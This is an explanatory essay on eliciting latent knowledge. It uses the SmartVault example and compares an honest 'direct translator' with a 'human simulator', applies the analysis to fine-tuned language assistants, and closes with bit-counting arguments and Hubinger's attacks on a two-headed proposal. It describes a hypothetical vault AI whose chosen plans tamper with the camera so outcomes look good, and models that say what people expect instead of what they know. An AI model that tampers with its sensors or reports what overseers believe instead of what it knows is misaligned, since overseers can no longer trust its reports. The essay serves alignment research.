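# Is a fine-tuned assistant an honest reporter of what its own network knows?

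## What is a reporter, and why might it say what people expect instead of what the model knows?

Machine-learning models often use information that never appears in their output. A model that predicts a security camera's footage may have to compute whether a burglar gets in, even though it outputs only images. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but does not necessarily state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a model to answer questions using its latent knowledge, when the same training could just as well produce answers that match what the questioner would have believed anyway.

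*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem and gave a worked example. The report deals with neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Most of the difficulty of ELK arises because two quite different ways of computing an answer can reach the same loss, and the examples then don't steer training toward either one.

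### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate them, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it predicts the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge from predicted footage whether the outcome is good, and a second model learns to reproduce their judgements. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

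The search optimises how the footage looks, so an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera may rate as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay that retells the example for general readers, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that extra sensors would hold up against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea that an owner would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

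The predictor, however, has to get the footage right. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will go on showing a diamond because a thief is about to cover the lens, then something in its computation must reflect the covered lens. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as two stages, one that works out what is going on and one that renders the result as video. They attach a second output, or "head", to the first stage, and this head is the reporter. It receives a question in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, reads the predictor's internal state and answers. An owner who could trust its answers could reject a plan because the reporter said "no", without understanding how the theft worked.

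Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of what a predictor "knows." Roughly, they count a reporter's wrong answer as a failure to report knowledge when three conditions hold: some feature of the predictor's computation tracks a fact in the outside world, that tracking causes its accurate forecasts, and the system handles language well enough to answer the same question correctly wherever people can check. They set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond one carbon atom at a time over many years, because they can show that a training method fails without settling what "the diamond" means in such cases.

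### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions whose answers people are sure of. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI running the vault, so that a person who sees the footage and the list of actions can follow everything that happens. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People label these scenes, and the reporter learns to reproduce the labels. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has a picture of the situation and describing that picture may be the most natural way to answer.

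To look for a way it could fail, they model both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for facts or quantities and whose arrows show which nodes depend on which. Given a few observations, one can calculate the probabilities of the other nodes' values. The person's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such node, and might instead have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

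A *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the predictor's net onto the person's. It loops over the predictor's points, finds where the diamond is and sets the person's location node to match, so its answer comes from the predictor's own representation of the situation. A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

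The example of the thief with the photograph has an easy version and a hard version. In the easy version, the tape slips and the photograph's edge shows on screen, while in the hard version the photograph fits perfectly. In both, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Case | What the camera shows | Truth | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
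| Easy: the photograph slips | A diamond, with the edge of a photograph | No | No | No | No |
| Hard: the photograph fits | A diamond | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A viewer can label the easy case correctly, and both reporters match the label. Nobody who watches the footage knows the answer in the hard case, which is the case the diamond's owner cares about, so the training set can't include a reliable label for it.

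Let *z* be the predictor's internal state for a scene, *v* the footage, *a* the actions and *q* the question. The direct translator computes T(*q*, *z*). An ideal human simulator computes H(*q*, *v*, *a*), the answer a person would give. People also wrote the training labels, so every label is H(*q*, *v*, *a*) and the simulator's loss is zero. The translator's loss is also zero if people labeled every training example correctly, because T and H then agree on all of them. Training on such data might yield either function.

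This argument concerns what could happen and doesn't estimate how often it would. ARC's method is a kind of game in which one side proposes a way of training and the other looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case, however unusual, is enough to reject the proposal. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that real networks consist of tidy Bayes nets, but they expect that a messier predictor would, if anything, make honest reporting harder. Only work on real networks can check that judgement.

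Better labels rule out some reporters that simulate a human, but not all of them. Suppose the labels come from the person who operates the vault, who knows what she did. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses, and she exploits one that an observer wouldn't think to check. Her label is right where the observer's would be wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer now does worse than the direct translator. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, still does as well as the direct translator. But it would give wrong answers if the camera's memory were corrupted by something no human knows about, such as a quirk of transistor physics. Christiano and colleagues also consider people who label with the help of AI assistants, and people who adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, and find that each approach leaves cases where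 the reporter can still be wrong.

None of these ways of collecting labels rules out the human simulator, so the next proposals focus on how a reporter computes its answers instead of what it answers. Developers could add a regularizer, a penalty in the training loss that favours one kind of solution among those that fit the data. It might penalize the simulator more than the honest reporter, for instance because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning.

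### What a wrong label does

So far the people who label the scenes have made no mistakes. A mistake breaks the tie in favour of the simulator. Suppose one of the perfect photographs slips into the training set and the labeller marks the diamond as safe. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and training counts this as an error. The human simulator reproduces the labeller's mistake and incurs no loss. With *k* such labels among *n* examples, and a loss of 1 for each answer that disagrees with its label, the translator's average loss is *k*/*n* and the simulator's is 0. Training now favours the simulator unless a regularizer is strong enough to outweigh this difference.

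Systematic labelling mistakes, which follow from what the labeller saw and believed, favour a reporter that says what people expect over one that says what the model knows. Random mistakes, such as typing errors, penalise both reporters equally because neither could have predicted them.

The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a simpler example. A developer marks true answers to questions about superstitions as right and false answers as wrong, but mislabels one. The full set of labels now fits the rule "tell the questioner what they think is true" rather than "tell the truth."

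Christiano and colleagues leave labelling errors to an appendix. They argue that even flawless labels don't favour the direct translator over a reporter that says what people expect, and that any method that really favours the direct translator would tolerate some errors. How many it tolerates depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does little harm, but if the method needs a billion examples without an error, the rate has to be about one in a billion.

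Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to make error rates low enough. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A second AI could point out how the labeller might be wrong, so that doubtful cases are left out. Developers could also trace the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter and recheck them. They think the necessary error rates look achievable with enough care, but they offer no experiment to show it. They also note that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put more weight on bad data than they do in an earlier discussion of essentially the same failure.

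### From predictor to assistant

Today's AI assistants also start out as predictors. In pre-training, developers adjust a network's weights on a very large body of text so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the text before it. Training on a web page with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" after the first five words. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data and code for every stage of one family of models in *Olmo 3* (2025), and their main pre-training run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

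Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If someone asks it what happens when you break a mirror, it may well continue with seven years of bad luck, because passages that begin that way often end that way. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* uses this example and supposes that the same model would answer no if asked whether the superstition was true. The essay did not test that second question, but the example is still a fair illustration of a model having information that it does not state.

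Post-training is all the training after that. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with example answers. In a typical example from *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the request is an instruction to translate a sentence into French, along with the sentence, and the answer is the translation the developer wants.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer someone preferred. Developers can adjust the weights directly on these pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Or they can train a separate reward model to predict the preferences and use its scores in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more probable (*From Tokens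 To Agents*, 2026). The scorer can also be a program. For maths problems, the developers of Olmo 3 use one that compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0.

If post-training produced a human simulator, it would probably simulate the people whose judgments it was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes who those people were. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The set with example answers had about 13,000 prompts, and the set with rankings had 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts were used for reinforcement learning, where the reward model did the grading. Ouyang and colleagues say the resulting model follows the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors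 and the researchers themselves.

Olmo 3's training relies much less on people. For its reasoning variant, the preferred answer in each pair came from a large language model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, about a fifth are general conversation, which another language model grades, and programs check the rest. When a program labels code by running it against test cases, the label doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the code, so at least some of the training data favour no one's opinions. Such data cover only questions whose answers a person or program can check.

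Post-training makes answers more accurate where researchers can grade them. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models answer questions truthfully, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, its base model. This gain doesn't show which kind of reporter training produced, because a network that had learned to simulate a well-informed grader would improve on the benchmark just as much as one that had learned to report its own information.

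An assistant answers questions by drawing on what pre-training put into a predictor, which is the job Christiano and colleagues gave the reporter. Their reporter is an extra part alongside the predictor, and the penalties they consider apply to that part. An assistant has no such part to penalise, because post-training changes the weights of the predictor itself, which pre-training had shaped to forecast what people write. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this difficulty for language models, whose words might express their own beliefs or "simply make predictions about what a human would say". Which of these does an assistant do on questions that nobody can check? And do any of the penalties designed for a separate reporter still favour the honest answer when the reporter and the predictor are one network?

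## How does training an assistant differ from attaching a reporter?

Training a separate reporter adjusts only the reporter's own weights, while fine-tuning an assistant adjusts all the weights of the predictor, which pre-training has already given most of the model's abilities. A penalty in the training loss can act only on the weights being adjusted, so the same penalty measures something different in the two cases.

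### The two objectives

Christiano and colleagues describe the training of a separate reporter in pseudocode. In symbols, the simplest version is:

minimise over *ρ*: average of *L*(*R*(*q*, *z*; *ρ*)) + *λ*‖*ρ*‖²

As before, *q* is a question about a scene and *z* is the predictor's internal state for that scene. *R* is the reporter and *ρ* is its weights. *L* is the question-answering loss, which is 0 when a person judges the answer good and larger otherwise. The average is over the scenes that people have labelled. ‖*ρ*‖² is the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights, a rough measure of complexity that Christiano and colleagues say is probably not the most realistic one. *λ* sets how much complexity counts, and is 0.1 in their code. The predictor's weights stay fixed and affect the result only through *z*.

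With flawless labels, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, so the penalty determines which one training favours. Suppose the translator's squared weights add up to 50 and the simulator's to 80. With *λ* at 0.1, their penalties are 5 and 8, and training favours the translator. The penalty is zero only when every weight is zero, so everything a reporter needs in order to answer adds to it, including any model of how people reason.

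For instruction tuning the problem becomes:

minimise over *φ*, starting from *φ* = *θ*₀: average of −log *p*(*y* | *q*; *φ*) + *λD*(*φ*, *θ*₀)

*θ*₀ stands for the base model's weights and *φ* for those of the network in training, which has just as many. *q* is now a request, *y* is the example answer, and *p*(*y* | *q*; *φ*) is the probability the network gives that answer. The loss adds up the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in the formula in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper about software for this kind of training. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. *D* measures how far the weights have moved, for instance as the sum of the squared differences, ‖*φ* − *θ*₀‖².

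The reporter's penalty applies directly to the size of its weights, but a penalty meant to tell one kind of assistant from another has to apply to how far training moves the weights from the base model, *δ* = *φ* − *θ*₀. The squared norm of the assistant's weights is ‖*φ*‖² = ‖*θ*₀‖² + 2*θ*₀·*δ* + ‖*δ*‖². The first term is the same for every possible assistant. The second falls when training shrinks weights that the base model already had, whether or not they have anything to do with answering questions. Only ‖*δ*‖² measures what post-training added.

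A separate reporter has to learn everything it contains, whereas an assistant only has to learn what the base model couldn't already do, so different solutions are easy to learn in each case. Training an assistant can also change the network's internal state, *z*, which stays fixed when a separate reporter is trained. An assistant might therefore accurately describe an internal state that post-training has altered.

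In practice, training often omits the penalty. The supervised loss in *OpenRLHF* has no distance term, so only the starting point and the length of training keep the network near the base model. Christiano and colleagues count early stopping, ending training before the network fits its examples too closely, as a way to penalise complexity. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their example answers for 16 passes, although the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one. They kept training past that point because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

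### The conditions on a solution

The ELK report doesn't require a separate reporter. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any model trained by gradient descent, whether to predict video, predict human labels for images or earn reward. A solution modifies the model so that, after producing its usual outputs, it can also answer a question in ordinary language. The training may use a different loss from the start, or it may fine-tune the original model on a new loss after it has been trained, as post-training does.

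*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) sets three conditions for a solution. The modified model must run in about the same time as the original. When it isn't asked a question, its loss on the original task must be similar to the original model's. And it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The third condition is the ELK problem. The first two ensure that the modified model isn't much slower or less accurate, which would give developers a reason to keep using the original.

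Ordinary post-training meets the condition on run time because the network keeps its architecture, so each token takes as long to compute as before. Some assistants take longer to answer because they write out long reasoning first, but that is a choice about how to use the network.

The condition on loss is harder to meet. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with assistants that developers had made from them by preference training. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The assistants predicted consistently worse than their base models across nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and news stories written after the models were built. They did worse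 even on collections of instructions and chat, the kind of text that post-training is meant to suit.

Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection to see whether the assistants could recover the lost ability, but the assistants remained worse. They were also worse at ranking possible next words by likelihood, so overconfident probabilities don't explain the whole loss. The study covers a few models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't repeat the training runs, and Li and colleagues say only that the ability is not trivial to recover. Still, on this evidence ordinary post-training fails the condition.

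The implications for latent knowledge are less clear. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from each model's internal activations. The base model's activations predicted the assistant's text better than the assistant's activations predicted the base model's text. Li and colleagues suggest that the assistant may hold a subset of the base model's information. If so, the assistant has lost some of what the base model knew and couldn't report it even if it were honest. But the assistant may instead have kept the facts and stopped imitating every kind of writer, which would also raise its perplexity.

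### What reinforcement learning adds

Some developers do add terms that keep the network close to an earlier version. Ouyang and colleagues used two such terms when they trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning:

maximise over *φ*: average of [*r*(*q*, *y*) − *β* log(*p*(*y* | *q*; *φ*) / *p*(*y* | *q*; *θ*ref))] + *γ* × average of log *p*(*x*; *φ*)

The network writes an answer *y* to the request *q*, and *r* is the reward model's score for that answer. The *β* term penalizes the network for giving its answers a higher probability than a reference model with weights *θ*ref would. The *γ* term rewards it for predicting a passage *x* from the pre-training data.

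The *γ* term closely matches the condition on loss. When Ouyang and colleagues set *γ* to 0, the trained model scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Adding the term greatly reduced these drops without lowering the contractors' ratings. But preserving prediction didn't guarantee truthful answers. The smallest model trained with the term did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger ones improved.

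Later developers kept this idea but often changed the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also mixed in pre-training text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used instruction-tuning examples instead because the pre-training data was unavailable. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) added a prediction loss on a small number of requests with answers from human annotators, to stop the model from forgetting abilities. When examples of answered requests replace pre-training text, the term preserves the way the model answered requests after instruction tuning but does little to preserve the base model's prediction of ordinary text.

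The *β* term penalises distance from the reference model in output probabilities instead of weights. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and the network in training gives it 0.9. The logarithm of the ratio is about 3.8, so a *β* of 0.1 reduces the answer's reward by 0.38. The average of this logarithm over the network's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ouyang and colleagues added the term to stop the network from over-optimising the reward model, whose scores only approximate what people prefer.

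InstructGPT's KL penalty is a poor substitute for the regularizers in the ELK report for two reasons. First, its reference is the model after instruction tuning, so it doesn't penalize changes made by instruction tuning. The more serious problem is that it depends only on outputs. If a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers with the same probabilities on the training requests, they receive the same penalty, however differently they compute those answers, so the penalty can't favor one over the other. A KL penalty could still help if the reference model were already honest, since it would discourage training from moving the model away from that honesty.

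### From a probe to the whole network

A separate reporter and a fully post-trained assistant are the two ends of a range. The probe, at one end, is a small classifier that reads the activations of a frozen network. A larger head on a frozen network can do more with the same activations. An adapter keeps the original weights but adds a small trainable matrix to some of them, and full fine-tuning changes every weight.

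The number of trainable weights varies widely. Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that each layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token.

| Design | What training adjusts | Trainable numbers | Does the predictor's internal state change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | One weight per activation and a constant | 4,097 | No |
| Frozen network with a two-layer head | The head, with 4,096 hidden units and a yes-or-no output | About 16.8 million | No |
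| Rank-16 adapter | Additions to two square matrices per layer | About 8.4 million | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | About 7 billion | Yes |

The adapter's parameter count follows from how it stores a change. Each layer multiplies its activations by several weight matrices, called projections. A square projection *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. The adapter replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together *B* and *A* have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries. Two projections in each of 32 layers give 8,388,608 entries, about 0.12% of the full network. The rank, here 16, strictly limits how complicated the change to each matrix can be, whereas the penalty ‖*φ* − *θ*₀‖² still allows a large change if it reduces the rest of the loss enough.

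The head in the table has twice as many trainable numbers as the adapter, but it is more conservative in one respect because it can't affect what the predictor computes. The adapter changes the calculation in every layer, so the internal state behind the network's answer may differ from the base model's.

It also matters for the condition on loss. A probe or a head meets this condition exactly, because the predictor's outputs stay the same. Developers could get the same result with an adapter by switching it off whenever nobody is asking a question. But to answer a question about a passage, the adapted network would have to process the passage again, which would roughly double the time, and it would be reporting on that second pass, not the original one. Keeping a copy of the base model next to a fully fine-tuned assistant has the same drawback, because the assistant's account of what it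 computed is only evidence about what the base model computed.

Researchers have studied both approaches. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) treats ELK as a search for patterns in activations that track the truth even when the model's output doesn't. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead fine-tunes the answering model itself to admit its mistakes.

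### Where the analogy fails

Most post-training doesn't consist of questions with true answers, although the assistant objective above is written as if it did. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model, about 57% were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. One of their example prompts is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. For this prompt, there is no fact about the bear that a direct translator could report or belief about it that a human simulator could copy.

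Even where a question has a true answer, the training signal mixes truth with other qualities. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The reward model learned which of two answers a person would prefer, which may not be the one the person believes. Someone might choose a clear and confident answer over a hedged one while doubting both. So an assistant could learn a third strategy, which is to say what people like to read. Refusals are a further problem, because if an assistant declines to explain how to make a poison, we can't tell from the refusal whether it would have given the true recipe or a popular mistaken one.

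The other difference is what the predictor predicts. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts camera footage, and because a camera records whatever light reaches it, the predictor has to track the covered lens. A language model forecasts what people write. Tracking the facts helps it predict reports of measurements, match results or program output, but tracking a superstition helps it predict writers who repeat the superstition. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a model knows something, none of which they treat as necessary, and one is that the information helps the model achieve a low loss. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, pre-training does little to push the network towards the truth, and there may be no latent knowledge to elicit. An assistant that repeats the mistake would then be ignorant rather than dishonest.

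The phrase "when not given a question" is also less clear for a language model. The SmartVault's footage and the reporter's answers come from different parts of the system, but a language model uses the same output to predict text and to answer questions. A base model that reads a question on a web forum has to predict the reply a forum user would write, mistakes included. Post-training changes that prediction, so an assistant can't answer such questions honestly and also match the base model's loss on every forum page, unless something in the input shows whether it should answer the question or predict the forum reply. Chat formatting can do this. But Li and colleagues found that prediction also got worse on encyclopedia articles and news, where nobody had asked the model anything.

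The condition about knowledge is the hardest to check in an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they had no way to infer. They instead measured whether the model's statements about the world were true. That measurement can't distinguish a model that reports what its own network knows from one that says what well-informed people would say.

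## Does sharing weights make imitating people cheaper than honest translation?

To predict what people write, a network needs some model of what they believe and how they express it. An assistant built from that network could answer a new question by working out what a person would say, and post-training would have to add very little for this. Post-training may have to add more for honest answers, because if the network holds a fact in a form unlike the way people talk about it, that form has to be turned into words.

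Christiano raised this worry in 2021, before the ELK report came out. He imagined a network that predicts events and also answers questions about them, and whose world model includes the people who label its training data. A human simulator then only has to look up the answer those people would write down, which the world model already contains. A direct translator needs rules that connect the world model to natural language, and a naive version of those rules would have to cover the meanings of a great many words. A preference for simple solutions might help honesty when the reporter is a separate part, but it would favour imitation here, where one network does both jobs.

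In an appendix on weight sharing, Christiano and colleagues write that if developers train the predictor and the reporter jointly, it "seems almost inevitable" that the reporter will reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour. They still set this case aside, for two reasons. First, they consider a reporter that builds its own model of people the harder problem. Even if someone found a way to prevent reuse, the reporter could still build its own model, and that might be simpler than translating honestly. A method that prevents this would have to exploit something other than simplicity, and they expect it to work against reuse too, because the two kinds of simulator are otherwise much alike. Second, a reporter that builds its own model is a more general counterexample, since it could arise whatever the predictor predicts.

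The weak point is the claim that the two simulators are otherwise alike. A reporter that models people on its own has to reason like a person each time it answers, so a limit on its computation may hurt it. If the predictor has already worked out what a person would say in order to predict the next word, a reporter that reuses the result avoids that work. A penalty on computation could then work against a separate simulator but not against an assistant.

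Christiano and colleagues also doubt that sharing could make honesty easier. Rewarding a reporter for helping to explain the people inside the predictor would not favor a direct translator, because a human simulator describes how those people answer just as completely. In the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues, the simulator is also simpler. Any advantage for the translator would have to come from parts of the predictor unrelated to people. The researchers expect attempts to exploit sharing to amount to "treading water."

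### The costs in bits

The complexity of a solution is the number of bits needed to specify it, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A simplicity prior halves a solution's probability for every extra bit. Researchers often use such a prior as a rough model of which solutions gradient descent tends to find, although gradient descent doesn't literally count bits.

Suppose a model of how people reason takes 1,000,000 bits, rules for translating the predictor's knowledge into words take 100,000, and a pointer to something the network already contains takes 100. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

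| Design | Added bits for the human simulator | Added bits for the direct translator | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporter | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Translator, by 900,000 |
| Shared weights, with a model of people but no translation | 100 | 100,000 | Simulator, by 99,900 |
| Shared weights, with a model of people and a translation | 100 | 100 | Neither |

With a separate reporter, simplicity favors the translator only because the invented translation is shorter than the invented model of people, which may not be true for a large predictor. Sharing weights removes nearly all of the complexity that the simulator adds. If the network has also learned to put its knowledge into words, sharing weights does the same for the translator, and simplicity no longer favors either one.

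The size of the gap matters because training examples can outweigh a preference for simplicity. If the SmartVault's operator writes the labels, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get some of them wrong. If each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, each question the simulator gets wrong favours the honest reporter by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. It would take about 15,000 such questions to cancel a gap of 99,900 bits, but only two if the two pointers differed by 10 bits. These questions would not count against a reporter that simulates the operator, because its answers would match the labels.

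### Does a language model already have the words?

Whether an assistant resembles the second or the third row of the table depends on what pre-training left in the network. A good argument for the third row is that a language model learned nearly everything it knows from sentences, whereas the SmartVault's predictor learned from video and had no need to describe a diamond in English. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia learned this by predicting sentences about Canberra, and the same training taught it to produce them. Post-training might then only have to select an existing way of putting the model's knowledge into words.

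Hubinger (2021) makes a more general version of this argument in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of his work with Christiano. He considers a model that starts from a picture of the world, draws conclusions by logical deduction and then turns those conclusions into an answer. An honest version of the last step reads the question as a claim about the world and checks it. A mimicking version treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a conclusion of the form "a person shown this string replies as follows". The mimicking step is much simpler by itself because it doesn't need to interpret the question. But a picture of the world that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language, and Hubinger thinks it very plausible that the honest step could reuse enough of it to make up the difference in complexity.

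He then gives two ways this could fail. The model might represent people at the level of individual neurons, so that the meanings of words are present but hard to extract. With the invented numbers, the translator would still need close to 100,000 bits. Or the model might contain a tidy account of how people get from beliefs to sentences, with their biases and errors built in. The simplest way to reuse that account is to copy all of it, including the mistakes, and then the supposedly honest step gives the same answers as the mimicking one.

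The second failure seems more serious for language models, because pre-training often teaches them to turn facts into words by modeling what some writer believes. Where most writers are wrong, the computation that is easiest to reuse may reproduce their mistake, even if the network also has the information to correct it.

A network might also learn facts that no author could have stated, such as a regularity spread over thousands of documents that none of their writers noticed. Learning the regularity helps the network predict what comes next, but since nobody described it, pre-training gave the network no reason to connect it with a description. Christiano and colleagues note that researchers can recognise some of the computations inside large language models and not others. They think these models might share our concepts, but might also compute some things that are alien and have no short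 explanation.

So the second and third rows could both be right about the same assistant, for different questions. Suppose it takes 100 bits to select the existing route for facts that people write about, and another 20,000 to translate the rest. The labelled examples contain only questions that people could answer, so the assistant would fit them equally well without the extra 20,000 bits, and a preference for simplicity would leave those bits out. The assistant would then report its knowledge on ordinary questions and do something else, perhaps imitate people, on the ones where people most need its help.

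Some of this can be tested. For example, a story might say that Anne puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a coat pocket. A network has to track Anne's belief to predict where she will look, and the keys' actual location to predict where Ben will find them. Such cases are common in fiction, news and court reports, so pre-training puts some pressure on a network to represent belief and fact separately. A researcher could train one probe to read the keys' location from the activations and another to read Anne's belief, test both on new stories, and then alter one of the two activation patterns to see whether only the matching answer changes.

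The second half of that test matters because a pattern that matches the truth on easy examples may represent what people think rather than what is true. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility for interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings to learn what it computes. A researcher looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggest that the neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the difference, at least when a single neuron carries the information.

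Neither the ELK report nor Hubinger's post includes an experiment of this kind. Mallen and colleagues searched for activations that track the truth when a model's output doesn't. This is relevant to half of the question, since such activations would give an honest assistant something to report, but it doesn't show how easily the assistant could report people's beliefs instead. Even if a model clearly separated the truth from Anne's beliefs in stories about her, a reader can tell from the story that Anne is wrong. That leaves the more worrying cases untested, where the person asking the question is wrong and nothing written down reveals it.

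### Making honest answers "pay for themselves"

Christiano's own response in 2021 was to change how training counts complexity. He observed that an honest model stores the meanings of words twice, once in its translation rules and once in its model of the people who use those words. If training could derive the second copy from the first, the saving would offset the complexity that the translation adds.

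Hubinger restates the proposal as a recipe for choosing a model at random, with simple models more likely:

1. Give the model two output heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a person would answer.
2. Divide its parameters into two groups. The first specifies both heads and the whole picture of the world except for the people in it, which leaves a gap where the model of people belongs. The second group fills the gap.
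3. Draw the first group at random from the simplicity prior.
4. Draw the second group in the same way, but discard it and draw again until the two heads agree on every question in the training set.
5. Keep the models whose answers fit the training labels.

The saving comes from the fourth step. Let *R* be the number of bits needed for the world apart from people. With the invented numbers from before, and no special procedure, a model that only imitates costs *R* + 1,000,000 + 100 bits, and a model that only translates honestly costs *R* + 1,000,000 + 100,000. The two-headed model costs

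*R* + 100,000 + 100 + (1,000,000 − *s*)

where *s* is the saving. If a fraction *f* of the possible models of people would make the heads agree, then *s* = −log₂ *f*. Most randomly drawn people would talk nonsense, and the heads agree only when the simulated person uses words in the way the honest head does. If correct use of language is as hard to specify for a speaker as for a translator, *f* is about 2 to the power of −100,000 and *s* is about 100,000. The total is then *R* + 1,000,100, exactly what imitation costs.

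How many bits sharing weights saves depends on the training questions. If they exercise only 30,000 bits' worth of language, it saves 30,000 bits, and imitation still needs 70,000 fewer bits than honest translation. Even in the best case, the proposal only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano had a second stage in mind, in which developers add questions that a simple labelling process gets wrong and a more careful one gets right. Hubinger analyzes only the first stage, so he addresses only whether the tie can be reached.

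Nobody could carry out the recipe literally, because finding a suitable model of people by chance would take about 2^100,000 attempts. Training would have to approximate the recipe with gradient descent. The ELK report describes a related algorithm that keeps a second set of predictor weights and updates it alongside the real one, so that each step doesn't need a full new round of training.

### The problems Hubinger found

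Hubinger analysed the proposal with a game like ARC's, in which a defender proposes a training rule and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that the rule would favour over the honest one. The proposal's rule assumes that a picture of the world takes no more bits to specify in two pieces than in one. If dividing it takes 5,000 extra bits, a model that imitates people without dividing it beats the honest one by 5,000 bits. Hubinger called this the bit-splitting problem and had no satisfactory solution, though he thought it might disappear in networks that can grow during training and whose complexity penalty rises in proportion to their size.

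A worse difficulty is that the fourth step rewards much more than agreement between an honest head and an imitating one. It subtracts bits from a model's total for any condition that the second group of parameters has to meet, and adds only the bits needed to state the condition. An attacker can put the entire picture of the world into the second group and require only that it contain no contradictions. If one candidate in 2^200,000 passes, the imitating model saves 200,000 bits and scores far better than the two-headed one.

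The defender can add the same condition to the honest model, but consistency and agreement may save some of the same bits. A consistent picture of the world probably already contains a good deal of information about language. If consistency saves 40,000 of the 100,000 bits that agreement used to save, agreement saves only 60,000 more, and the honest model ends up needing 40,000 more bits than the imitator. Hubinger calls this the composition problem. It arises because the honest head belongs to the first group of parameters, so the new condition doesn't reduce the bits needed to specify it.

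He thinks the most damaging attack on the original version is probably one that uses the training data. The attacker requires the world model to predict one half of every training input from the other half. Only a very good world model can do that, so this condition may be enough to specify most of the model, including its knowledge of language. Requiring agreement with an honest head would then make the world model no simpler to specify.

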